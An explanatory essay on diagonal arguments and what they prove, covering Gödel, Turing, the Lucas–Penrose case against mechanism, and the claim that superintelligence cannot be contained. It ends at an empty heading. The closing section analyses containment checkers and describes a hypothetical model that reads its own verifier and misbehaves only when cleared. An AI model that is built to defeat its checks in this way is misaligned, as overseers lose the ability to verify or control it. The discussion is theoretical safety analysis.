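# Diagonal arguments about minds and AI: how to judge them and what they prove

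## How a diagonal argument works

A diagonal argument proves that a list or a procedure is incomplete by constructing an object that differs from every entry on the list. Georg Cantor used one in 1891 to show that no list contains every infinite sequence of two symbols. He constructed a sequence that differs from the first entry in its first symbol, from the second entry in its second symbol, and so on. In 1931 Kurt Gödel used the method to show that formal systems of arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements. Alan Turing used it in *On Computable Numbers* (1936) to show that no general method can answer certain questions about computing machines.

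Other writers have since drawn much larger conclusions from these theorems. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds are not machines. More recently, computer scientists have argued from Turing's work that no program could reliably keep an advanced AI from harming people. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list more than forty impossibility theorems that they consider relevant to AI, and conclude that the deductive ones "deny 100%-guarantees for security". The theorems are not in dispute, but whether they support these conclusions depends on their premises, which are easiest to see in very small cases.

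### A table with a flipped diagonal

Three programs, A, B and C, each take the text of a program as input and print "yes" or "no". The table records what each one prints.

| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | **yes** | no | no |
| Program B | yes | **no** | yes |
| Program C | no | no | **yes** |

The bold diagonal shows each program's answer to its own text: yes, no, yes. Flipping every entry gives a new row: no, yes, no. This row differs from A's in the first column, B's in the second and C's in the third, so it belongs to none of them. A fourth program, D, could give the answers in the new row, but adding D would also add a fourth column, and flipping the longer diagonal would produce another missing row.

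With three programs this is trivial, since eight rows are possible and only three are in the table. The method is useful for infinite lists, where we can't just count the rows. The diagonal is the most convenient path, but Yanofsky shows in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* that any path works if it picks one cell from each column and at least one from each row.

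### The contrarian and the halting problem

The same flip works on predictions. Suppose someone has written a predictor, a program that takes the text of any other program and predicts whether that program will print "yes" or "no". A second program runs the predictor on its own text and prints the opposite word. The predictor is wrong about this program whichever word it outputs. An agent or program that obtains a prediction of its own act and then does something else is a contrarian. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson making the same point about people, that anyone with perfect introspection could find out what they were going to do ten seconds later and then do something different.

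A bystander with a copy of the predictor can run it, see "yes", and know that the contrarian will print "no". The predictor might also have been right if its owner had kept the output hidden until the contrarian had acted. The contrarian defeats only the predictor inside it, and only because it can read the output before it acts.

Turning this into a theorem takes a few lines. The halting problem is the problem of telling, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops when someone runs it on that input. Suppose that a program `halts(p, x)` always returns the right answer. Then the following is a program too:

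```
program Q(p):
    if halts(p, p) returns "yes":
        loop forever
    otherwise:
        stop
```

If `halts(Q, Q)` returns "yes", Q loops forever when run on its own text, so "yes" was wrong. If it returns "no", Q stops, so "no" was wrong. So no program `halts` gives the right answer every time. Q is the diagonal instance for `halts`. Each checker has its own diagonal instance, a program built from that checker on which it must give a wrong answer or no answer.

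Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in his 1936 paper and that his machines run forever by design. His own argument uses the table more directly. Some machines print binary digits without end, and others print only finitely many. If a program could pick out the first kind, it could also list them, read the nth digit of the nth sequence and flip it. The flipped digits would form a computable sequence missing from the list of all such sequences, so no program can pick those machines out. From this Turing derived that no program can tell, for every machine, whether it will ever print the symbol 0, which is essentially the halting problem. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the problem in his 1958 book.

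Christopher Strachey, a British computer scientist, overstated what the proof rules out when he printed a version of it in *The Computer Journal* in 1965. He concluded that the function separating programs that terminate from programs that do not "cannot exist". In a letter that egdaylight discusses in a blog post on the exchange, H. G. ApSimon objected that the function plainly exists, since every program either terminates or does not, but that no program can compute it. ApSimon added that a contradiction shows that at least one of the hypotheses is false but not which one, and this applies to every argument of this type.

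A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is *undecidable* if no single program answers it correctly in every case. The term doesn't apply to a single case, such as one program and input, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly. A *checker* is a program or person that inspects another program for some property. It is *sound* if all its positive verdicts are true. An *abstaining checker* may answer "don't know", so it can be sound without settling every case.

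Such a checker is easy to build. `halts` can run the program it is examining for a million steps, return "yes" if the program stops within that time, and return "don't know" otherwise. If Q is built from this checker, then to examine Q the checker has to simulate Q running the checker, which uses up the million steps before Q gets any further. The checker therefore returns "don't know", so the real Q takes its second branch and stops. The checker has missed a program that halts, but it has not given a wrong answer. Undecidability means that every checker must give a wrong answer or no definite answer for some programs, and an engineer who is free to choose will often find that the lack of an answer does little harm.

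### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral thesis that the difficulty with halting extends to nearly everything a program computes. A property of the function from inputs to outputs that a program computes is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem states that, for every such property, no program can decide for all programs whether they have it.

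The proof uses the contrarian again. Suppose that a checker D decides the property. Choose one program, *a*, that has the property and another, *b*, that lacks it. Write a program R that first runs D on R's own text, then behaves exactly like *b* if D classifies R as having the property and like *a* if D classifies R as lacking it, so D is wrong about R either way. R needs access to its own text, which Yanofsky provides using Kleene's recursion theorem. The theorem states that for any computable way of rewriting programs, some program computes the same function before and after the rewriting. It also implies that some programs print their own complete text.

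Each phrase in the statement limits what it rules out. "What a program computes" excludes facts about the program's text, such as whether it contains a certain instruction, and facts about how it runs, such as whether it stops within five steps, which anyone can check by running it for five steps. "For all programs" leaves open whether a checker might succeed on every program in some narrower class. "Decide" means giving a correct yes or no every time, and some undecidable properties can still be tested in one direction. For example, a test for whether a program produces output on at least one input can run the program on all inputs in parallel, a little at a time. The test will eventually confirm the property if the program has it, but will run forever if it doesn't.

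Rice's theorem comes up in the debate about containing AI because "never harms people" looks like a non-trivial property of what a program does, at least if harm is defined precisely.

### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's theorems concern formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference from which a computer could list every theorem. A formal system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *complete* if it proves one or the other for every statement in its language. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system may prove falsehoods, as an example below shows.

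The first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system F that contains a small amount of arithmetic. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* makes this precise with Robinson arithmetic, a system of seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication. From the specification of F one can mechanically construct an arithmetical sentence G(F), the Gödel sentence of F, such that:

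- if F is consistent, F does not prove G(F);
- if F is also 1-consistent, F does not prove the negation of G(F).

A system is 1-consistent if it proves no false statement of the form "some number has property P", where a simple calculation can check whether any given number has P. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser removed this extra condition by using a slightly different sentence, so consistency alone is enough for incompleteness.

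The construction has three steps. Gödel first assigned a code number to every formula and every proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, and arithmetic can therefore express "the sentence with code x has a proof in F", usually written Prov(x). Finally comes the diagonal step, a lemma that gives, for any formula A(x), a sentence D that F proves equivalent to A applied to the code of D. With "x has no proof in F" in the role of A(x), the lemma delivers G(F):

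F proves: G(F) ↔ not Prov(code of G(F)).

Suppose F proves G(F). The proof is finite, so F can verify it by calculation and therefore also proves that G(F) has a proof. But by the equivalence, F also proves that G(F) has no proof, so F is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, G(F) has no proof in F, and G(F) is true because it is equivalent to that claim. G(F) is often paraphrased as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against taking this too literally, because the lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning.

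For the second theorem, F needs somewhat more arithmetic. Write Cons(F) for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "F is consistent". The argument in the last paragraph began from the consistency of F and ended with G(F), and it used only elementary reasoning about proofs. F can carry out that reasoning itself:

F proves: Cons(F) → G(F).

F proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". If F also proved Cons(F), it would therefore prove G(F). By the first theorem, a consistent F does not prove G(F), so it does not prove its own consistency either.

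A mathematician who looks at F from outside can prove that G(F) is true if F is consistent, but F can prove this conditional too. To declare G(F) true, the mathematician must also believe that F is consistent, and Gödel's theorem gives no grounds for that belief. Grounds may come from elsewhere. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen used a principle of induction that Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, cannot prove to show that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The dispute over Lucas and Penrose is about whether humans have such grounds for any system that might describe their own reasoning.

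The second theorem also gives the example promised above. If F is consistent, it does not prove Cons(F), so adding the axiom "F is inconsistent" produces a system that is still consistent, even though the new axiom is false. Consistency is therefore a much weaker guarantee than truth, and people arguing about minds and machines often confuse the two.

Some formal systems of mathematics are complete. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that arithmetic with addition and no multiplication is complete, and so is Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both operations. Popular accounts tend to leave out the conditions on Gödel's theorems. For example, Wolchover (2026) writes at the start of *What Do Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that no formal system of mathematics "can ever be complete". Gödel also did not find truths that nobody can ever prove. If we add Cons(F) to F as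 an axiom, the new system proves G(F), though it has a Gödel sentence of its own.

Turing explained that his theorem is different from Gödel's. Gödel exhibited statements that a particular formal system neither proves nor refutes. Logicians also call such a statement "undecidable" in that system, but undecidability in Turing's sense means that no method answers every question in an infinite class. The two theorems are still closely related. If a sound formal system settled every question of the form "does program p stop on input x?", a computer could solve the halting problem by listing the system's theorems until the answer appeared. Since no program can solve the halting problem, every sound formal system must leave some question about halting open.

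### The common pattern

The mathematician F. William Lawvere found the structure that these proofs share and published it in 1969. In his commentary to the 2006 reprint of the paper, *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, he describes the aim as demystifying Gödel and Tarski with "some very simple algebra". Lawvere used category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structures, but Yanofsky restates the result with ordinary sets and functions.

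Take a table with the same objects labelling its rows and its columns, and write f(t, s) for the entry in column t of row s. Let α be a flip, any operation that turns one entry into another. Define a new row g by applying the flip along the diagonal:

g(t) = α(f(t, t)).

If g is already in the table as row s, then its entry in column s is f(s, s). By the definition of g, that entry is also α(f(s, s)), so α leaves f(s, s) unchanged. A table therefore cannot contain every possible row if each row can be applied to itself and some flip changes every value.

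| Result | Rows of the table | Flip | What has to give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor | listed sequences of 0 and 1 | swap 0 and 1 | the list omits a sequence |
| Halting problem | programs, by the inputs on which they stop | stop if the answer is "no", loop if "yes" | no program computes the table |
| Gödel | formulas with one free variable | turn a sentence into "that sentence has no proof in F" | the flip leaves a sentence unchanged, up to provable equivalence: G(F) |

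In the last row, the argument runs in the opposite direction. The formulas of arithmetic are rich enough for the new row to appear in the table, so the flip must have a fixed point, which is the Gödel sentence. Similarly, if a predictor never returns an answer, the contrarian waits forever and does nothing, so giving no answer is a fixed point of its flip.

A contrarian can read an explicit third answer, such as "don't know", and react to it. Yanofsky gives the similar example of the strengthened liar, a sentence stating that it is itself false or meaningless. If we declare it meaningless, it turns out to be true. The contrarian still cannot prove the abstaining checker wrong, because "don't know" is not a claim about what the contrarian will do.

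According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, most of the deductive impossibility results in their survey rest on Lawvere's theorem. Lawvere had little patience with uses of Gödel outside mathematics, and suspected an agenda "for re-establishing belief as a substitute for science". His remark is about motives and doesn't refute any argument. Still, the theorem's simplicity is a reason for caution. If a few lines of algebra appear to settle the nature of the mind or the future of AI, the conclusion must depend mostly on the step from the table to the world.

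### Four checks

ApSimon's point about hypotheses is a reason to examine a diagonal argument's premises. The argument ends in a contradiction or a gap, and its author blames one premise, such as "the mind is a machine" or "this checker can keep us safe". That succeeds only if the other premises hold for the minds or machines in question. Four of them are worth checking every time.

The first is coverage, meaning which programs the theorem applies to. The halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out a method that works for all programs. Turing noted in a footnote that although no general process identifies the machines that print digits forever, we can often show that certain classes of machines do. An argument about one AI system, or about systems that engineers designed for inspection, has to explain why the general result applies to them.

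A diagonal argument also assumes that its target is consistent or accurate. G(F) is true if F is consistent, and Q refutes the claim that a checker never errs or abstains. A person who makes mistakes, or a checker with a known error rate, does not meet these conditions, so the theorem proves nothing about them without further argument.

The third check concerns idealization. Turing's machines have unlimited tape and time, and a formal system contains every theorem its rules will ever produce, including those whose proofs would not fit in the universe. Brains and computers are finite and break down. The idealization is harmless in some arguments, but in others the whole conclusion depends on it.

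Finally, the argument depends on the resources each side has. The contrarian has to run the predictor, or at least read its output, and still have time to act. If the predictor needs more memory than the contrarian has, or if its output is hidden, the proof that the predictor must fail no longer works.

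## Gödel's theorem as an argument that minds are not machines

Mechanism is the thesis that the human mind, at least in its mathematical output, is equivalent to some computer program. This means only that some program would produce exactly the statements of arithmetic that a person could establish, so a mechanist can accept that brains and computers work quite differently. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, notes that every stronger version of mechanism implies this weak one, so refuting it refutes them all.

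The idea of refuting the view that minds are machines with a diagonal argument is as old as Gödel's theorems. Krajewski quotes the logician Emil Post, who wrote in 1941 that once someone has built a machine to do logic, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Post said he first had this thought in 1924. On reflection, he rejected the conclusion that man is not a machine and claimed only that people cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can do.

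### Turing on infallible machines

Turing discussed a similar argument in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing. For certain logical systems, no machine can separate the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, so a machine built for this task must sometimes give no answer. A mathematician given one of the formulas that defeat the machine would look for new methods of proof and so, according to the argument, ought to reach a decision eventually.

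Turing replied that this comparison was unfair to the machine. Its builders could let it occasionally give a wrong answer where it would otherwise give no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, but we tend to overlook this and give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Several theorems come close to stating this, he added, but they don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes.

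In 1950 Turing returned to the subject in print, this time with a question that a given machine must get wrong if it answers at all. The question is whether a second machine, constructed from the first, will ever answer "yes" to anything. Turing granted that people who know the right answer feel superior to the machine, but he gave the feeling little weight, because people often give wrong answers too and outdoing one machine is not outdoing all machines at once. He also pointed out that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of similar limits.

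### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel gave his own view in the Gibbs Lecture, which he delivered in 1951 at Brown University, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. He argued that at least one of two things must be true:

- the human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine;
- there are Diophantine problems that are absolutely unsolvable.

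Diophantine problems concern the whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. "Absolutely" means that no proof the human mind could devise would settle the problem. This is a much stronger condition than being undecidable in one formal system.

Let K be the set of all arithmetical statements that human mathematicians could ever prove, and suppose that all of them are true. If the mind is equivalent to a machine, some program lists exactly the statements in K, so K is the set of theorems of a formal system. By the first incompleteness theorem, the Gödel sentence of that system is true but not in K. Its negation is false, so it isn't in K either. Human mathematicians can therefore never settle the sentence. Matiyasevich, Robinson, Davis and Putnam later showed that every Gödel sentence is equivalent to the claim that a particular Diophantine equation has no solution.

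The step from K to the unsolvable problem is a theorem, but the argument also makes two assumptions about people: that there is a definite set K, and that K contains only truths. Feferman, in *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, quotes a further caution from the philosopher George Boolos, who introduced the lecture when it was published in 1995. Boolos found it far from obvious what it means to say that a mind is a finite machine. He wrote that even if a Turing machine can represent the mind's theorem-proving, this leaves open how the machine represents it.

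The disjunction leaves open which alternative is true, and both may be. Gödel leaned toward the first. Sieg recounts that he had already claimed in 1939 that machines can never replace mathematicians, and that in a 1972 note he was still looking for an argument that the mind surpasses every finite machine. But he didn't think his theorem was enough to prove it. Krajewski quotes him telling the logician Hao Wang, also in 1972, that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically. However, Gödel said they could not prove that it was equivalent, or even that all its theorems of elementary number theory were correct.

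### Lucas's contest

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, claimed what Gödel had not, that the theorem proves mechanism false. His argument has six steps:

- L1. A machine works from a finite number of initial assumptions by a finite number of rules. The arithmetical statements it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
- L2. People can do simple arithmetic, so a machine equivalent to a human mind can too, and F contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply.
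- L3. F is consistent.
- L4. A consistent F does not prove its Gödel sentence G(F), so the machine cannot produce G(F) as true.
- L5. A human being can see that G(F) is true.
- L6. The mind is therefore not equivalent to this machine. The same reasoning works for any other machine, so mechanism is false.

L4 is Gödel's theorem. L1 is also a mathematical fact, provided that "machine" means something a Turing machine can imitate. Krajewski notes that parallel processing, neural networks and machine learning do not extend the class of computable functions, so L1 covers them too. Lucas also allowed for a machine with a random element, such as a counter of radioactive decays, if the random element only chooses between steps that the rules permit. F then contains everything the machine might produce.

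The other premises are about people. Hardly anyone would dispute L2. Lucas defends L3 by claiming that people are consistent apart from their mistakes, so an inconsistent machine would be a poor model of them. F itself proves that G(F) is true if F is consistent, so L5 requires the person to know that F is consistent. Lucas saw this and argued at length that a mind may properly assert its own consistency.

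Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist goes first and must name a definite machine. Lucas then produces its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds G(F) as an axiom, Lucas moves on to the Gödel sentence of the new system. The mechanist may also try a machine that adds G(F), then the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on without end. A finite rule generates this infinite series of axioms, so the result is again a formal system, and there is still a sentence it does not prove.

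The game is also Lucas's answer to Turing's remark about never beating all machines at once. Mechanism claims that some single machine is equivalent to the mind. To refute it, Lucas needs only the following:

For every machine M, there is a sentence that the mind can establish and M cannot.

The Gödel sentence may be different for each machine. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, although no whole number is larger than all the others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* quotes Lucas's later description of the argument as "a schema for constructing a disproof" of whatever mechanist thesis someone proposes.

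Lucas also considered a machine, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers, that adopts unproved conjectures as axioms and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that if the machine chooses its conjectures by a rule, the rule becomes part of the system and the Gödel construction applies again. If it chooses them at random, he admitted, the construction does not work against it, but he thought that such a machine would hardly look intelligent. His reply does not settle the case of a machine that withdraws some of its axioms, because the statements that it never withdraws need not be the theorems of any formal system, so L1 may fail for them.

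Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies to machines directly. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect on his original paper, Lucas (2003) explained that he chose Gödel's theorem because it raises questions of truth, which he thought bear on the nature of mind. The theorem shows that the Gödel sentence is true as well as unprovable.

### Penrose's first argument

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His version was close to Lucas's, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but used Turing's theorem. He stated the theorem in its most convenient form in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

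Number all programs, and write C(q, n) for the computation that program q carries out on input n. Suppose that a procedure A tries to identify computations that never stop. A signals success by stopping, so if A stops on the pair (q, n), then C(q, n) runs forever. Now give A the same number twice. A(n, n) is a computation on the single number n, so some program on the list carries it out. Call that program k:

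A(n, n) = C(k, n) for every n, and therefore A(k, k) = C(k, k).

If A(k, k) stopped, then C(k, k) would run forever. But these are the same computation, so it can't stop. C(k, k) therefore runs forever, and A never reports this. The argument about mathematicians then goes as follows:

- P1. Suppose that everything mathematicians can establish about which computations never stop comes from a single algorithm A.
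- P2. A is sound, meaning that it never reports that a computation runs forever when in fact it stops.
- P3. C(k, k) runs forever, and A does not report it.
- P4. Mathematicians can know what A is and that it is sound, so they can follow the proof of P3 and conclude that C(k, k) runs forever.
- P5. They have established something that A does not report, which contradicts P1.

P3 follows from P2 by the theorem. P2 and P4 are assumptions about mathematicians. For statements that a computation never stops, P2 is equivalent to Lucas's premise that F is consistent, although it looks stronger. Feferman explains why with an observation of the mathematician David Hilbert. Suppose that F contains basic arithmetic and proves that a certain computation never stops, when it actually stops after a thousand steps. Basic arithmetic is enough to verify those steps, so F also proves that the computation stops,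 which makes F inconsistent. A consistent system that contains basic arithmetic therefore never proves falsely that a computation runs forever.

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose's conclusion was that mathematicians do not ascertain truth by using "a knowably sound algorithm". The word "knowably" matters, because it leaves open that people might follow a sound algorithm without knowing it. Krajewski describes three possibilities that Penrose considered for a system equivalent to human mathematical thinking:

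- people can know the system, and can know that it is equivalent to them;
- they can know the system, but not that it is equivalent to them;
- they cannot know the system at all.

Krajewski agrees that no system that we can both understand and prove consistent is equivalent to us. The theorem does not exclude a system that people cannot recognize as their own or cannot know at all, so Penrose had to argue against these possibilities separately. Such a system might arise by evolution. Penrose rejected this idea in 1989 because he thought the slightest mutation would tend to make an algorithm useless. Krajewski objects that an argument about what is logically possible cannot rest on what is improbable in practice.

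### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a different argument. Penrose later called it the book's central argument and thought some commentators had missed it. It is meant to avoid P4's requirement that mathematicians examine the algorithm and become convinced that it is sound. The table closely follows the philosopher David Chalmers's formulation of the argument, as presented in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

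| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 | I am F: the formal system F captures all my reasoning | supposition to be refuted |
| Q2 | My reasoning is sound, and I know it | assumption about people |
| Q3 | F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with "I am F" as an extra axiom | follows from Q1 and Q2 |
| Q4 | I can therefore conclude that G(F′) is true | follows from Q3 by Gödel's theorem |
| Q5 | F′ does not prove G(F′) | follows from Q3 by Gödel's theorem |
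| Q6 | F′ proves whatever I can conclude on the supposition that I am F, including G(F′) | follows from Q1 and Q4, if F also captures my reasoning about myself |
| Q7 | Q5 and Q6 contradict each other, so I am not F | logic |

Suppose a mathematician, Ada, receives a specification of F and is told that F captures all her reasoning. F's axioms may be too complicated for her to judge, but she can still assume, for the sake of argument, that F does capture her reasoning (Q1). On that assumption, she could establish anything F proves. She is confident that everything she can establish is true (Q2), so F must be sound.

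Ada next adds the supposition "I am F" to F as an axiom, which gives a new system, F′. She is assuming that the axiom is true, and adding a true axiom to a sound system gives another sound system, so F′ is sound (Q3). A sound system is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem G(F′) is true and F′ does not prove it. Ada can follow this reasoning and conclude that G(F′) is true (Q4). But if F captures all her reasoning, then F′ captures all the reasoning she can do on the supposition that she is F. She has just reached G(F′) by such reasoning, so F′ must prove it (Q6). The supposition has led to a contradiction, so Ada is not F. She could make the same argument about any other system that someone specified.

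The argument needs F′ because Ada cannot conclude that G(F) is true without supposing that she is F. Without that supposition, she has established only "if I am F, then G(F) is true". F could prove this conditional without proving G(F), so there would be no contradiction. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can use the supposition just as Ada does.

Q3 also shows why the argument assumes soundness, although Lucas assumed only consistency. Adding a true axiom to a system that is merely consistent can produce a contradiction. Feferman's example is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, but adding the true statement that it is consistent produces a contradiction, because that statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent too. Adding a true axiom to a sound system can't produce a contradiction, because all the system's theorems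 are true. Feferman found that Penrose used "sound" in more than one sense and made several other logical errors, but did not think these errors alone undermined Penrose's conclusions.

Steps Q2 and Q6 contain assumptions about people. Q2 claims that human mathematical reasoning is sound and that mathematicians know beyond doubt that it is. The commentator Daryl McCullough separated these two claims. Penrose applied them only to what mathematicians regard as "unassailable" truth, since mathematicians obviously make mistakes elsewhere. Chalmers considered Q2 the weakest point of the argument. Q6 assumes that F captures everything Ada can work out about herself as well as her arithmetic. A system that deals only with numbers cannot express "I am F", so F must be a richer system than the one in Lucas's argument.

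### What Lucas and Penrose concluded about AI

Lucas wrote that machines are undoubtedly superior to people in some respects, and that they can produce many truths of arithmetic far better than people can. He called the question they cannot answer "niggling, even trivial". He thought engineers could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, but never one that simulates all of it. That limit was enough for his main purpose, defending free will against the view that human beings are determined automata.

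Lucas even allowed that engineers might one day construct a mind. Turing had suggested that machines above some critical level of complexity might behave quite differently from simple ones, and Lucas agreed that such a machine might become unpredictable and answer its Gödel question correctly. He would then no longer count it as a machine, whatever it looked like, and its builders would have created a mind. As Krajewski observes, the dispute is then partly about the word "machine". Lucas's argument, if it succeeds, shows that no Turing machine is equivalent to a human mind, but it leaves open whether people could build something else that is.

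Penrose reasoned that if mathematical understanding is not computational, something in the brain must work in a way that no computer can simulate. He looked for it in quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells, and expected that explaining consciousness would require a new physical theory. He rejected strong AI, the view that a machine could in principle have the same cognitive abilities as a human being. A robot mathematician might make errors and correct them, but Penrose held that if it worked by computation, the same argument would apply to its own standard of unassailable truth.

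Feferman shared much of this outlook. He found computational models of the mind extremely implausible because mathematicians find proofs through insight and inspiration rather than by searching mechanically through all possible derivations. But he wrote that Penrose's Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

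## The halting problem as an argument that AI cannot be contained

Lucas and Penrose used diagonal arguments to claim that people can do something no machine can do. Other writers have used the same mathematics to argue that nobody could write a program that reliably keeps a highly capable AI from doing harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues set out the best-known version in a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016). Their published version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) has the same title and theorem but more qualifications.

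They take the term "superintelligence" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who means an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". They model it as a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. Containing R means preventing it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and letting it act otherwise. Sealing R off completely would not count as containment, because it would also block harmless actions and give up the benefits people built R for.

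### The reduction from halting

The argument grants the defenders of containment a great deal. It supposes that people have agreed on exactly what counts as harm and have expressed this in a programming language. They then need two programs:

- Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D harms people and "false" if it doesn't, always in finite time.
- Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D), blocks R if the answer is "true" and lets it run if the answer is "false".

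To prove that Harm is impossible, the paper uses a reduction, which is a mechanical way of turning every case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. Here it turns questions about halting into questions about harm, using a very short program:

```
program HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on input I
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans stands for any procedure that harms people and finishes in finite time. Running T on I is a pure calculation, cut off from the outside world, so this step harms nobody. In premise form, the argument is:

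- H1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program R and every input D.
- H2. HaltHarm harms people on input (T, I) if and only if T eventually stops on I.
- H3. Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) therefore returns "true" exactly when T stops on I, so anyone who has Harm can solve the halting problem.
- H4. No program solves the halting problem, so Harm does not exist.
- H5. Anyone could read off Harm's answers from what Control blocks and what it allows, so Control does not exist either.
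- H6. A superintelligence can run any program on any input, and it has at least one way to harm people.
- H7. No program can therefore contain a superintelligence.

The steps from H1 to H5 are sound. They use nothing about intelligence, and the harm could be any act. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) uses opening a safe instead, and gives an example in which T searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. The conjecture, which is still unresolved, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program opens the safe if it finds an even number above 2 that isn't. A gatekeeper who could certify that this program never opens the safe would have proved the conjecture.

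H5 depends on the "if and only if" in the definition of containment. A version of Control that blocked every program it could not show to be harmless would never let a harmful one act. But it would also block some harmless programs, including HaltHarm for some choices of T and I, so it would not count as containment in the paper's sense. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers, blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one.

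### Where the diagonal step is

HaltHarm never calls Harm, so it is not a contrarian. The diagonal step is in the proof of Turing's theorem, which the argument invokes at H4. To see what that step does here, we have to put the two proofs together.

By H3, a working Harm would give us the program `halts` from the first section, which could check whether p stops on x by using Harm to check whether HaltHarm harms people on (p, x). Suppose we build the contrarian Q from this version of `halts` and run HaltHarm on (Q, Q). HaltHarm first runs Q on Q's own text, and Q calls Harm to check whether HaltHarm will harm people on (Q, Q). If Harm returns "true", Q loops forever, so HaltHarm never reaches its second line and harms nobody. If Harm returns "false", Q stops and HaltHarm goes on to harm people.

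HaltHarm with the input (Q, Q) is therefore the diagonal instance for Harm. It does harm only if the checker has cleared it, which is possible because it contains a copy of the checker.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) construct the contrarian explicitly. They assume a judge, a function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input, and a verifier meant to tell whether a model's outputs will always satisfy the judge. They then describe a model that runs the verifier on its own code. If the verifier classifies the model as aligned, the model produces an unacceptable output, and otherwise it behaves well. Melo and colleagues do not conclude that aligned AI is impossible, and they recommend building models from components and operations that engineers have already proved to be aligned, instead of trying to verify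 an arbitrary model afterwards.

### From arbitrary programs to a superintelligence

H4 is about all programs, while a superintelligence would be one program, or at most a few. H6 (Assumption 2 in the paper) is meant to connect the two. According to the paper, R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine (a single machine that can imitate any other from a description of it) because R and the state of the world are "arbitrarily complex". D must include all the inputs that such a machine can process, and R's language must contain at least one operation that harms people.

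This is an assumption about what R can do, but to show that the harm question is undecidable for one particular R, we need to know what R will do. We would have to be able to construct, from any T and I, an input on which R harms people if and only if T stops on I.

A web browser meets the corresponding condition for a harmless act such as turning the screen red, because someone can write a page that makes the browser run T on I and then turn the screen red. So no program can tell, for every page, whether a browser with unlimited memory and time will ever turn the screen red. Likewise, no program could tell, for every input, whether a superintelligence that carried out any instructions it found there would cause harm. But a superintelligence that could run T on I and would never harm anyone afterwards, whatever the result, also satisfies Assumption 2. For this R, a program that always prints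 "false" answers the harm question correctly for every input. Finding out that an AI is of this kind might be extremely hard, but H1 to H5 give no reason to think it impossible. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, also identified this assumption as the weak point, since engineers can verify particular programs and could build an AI that does not run arbitrary ones.

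The assumption has some basis. An AI that runs code it has found or received is more like a browser than a pocket calculator. Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that people will want superintelligent machines for problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change, and that these machines will need powerful sensors and a general-purpose programming language. That is a good reason to expect R to be versatile, but it doesn't show that R will execute any program and then do harm if the program halts.

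The paper also claims that Harm would have to simulate R's execution, but the proof doesn't depend on this. A checker can sometimes judge a program by reading it. If harm requires an explicit operation, as in the paper's model, a checker can clear, without running it, a program that only prints a greeting and stops. The theorem rules out a perfect general checker whether or not it simulates programs, so the difficulty of simulating a superintelligence is a separate matter.

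### The qualifications in the paper

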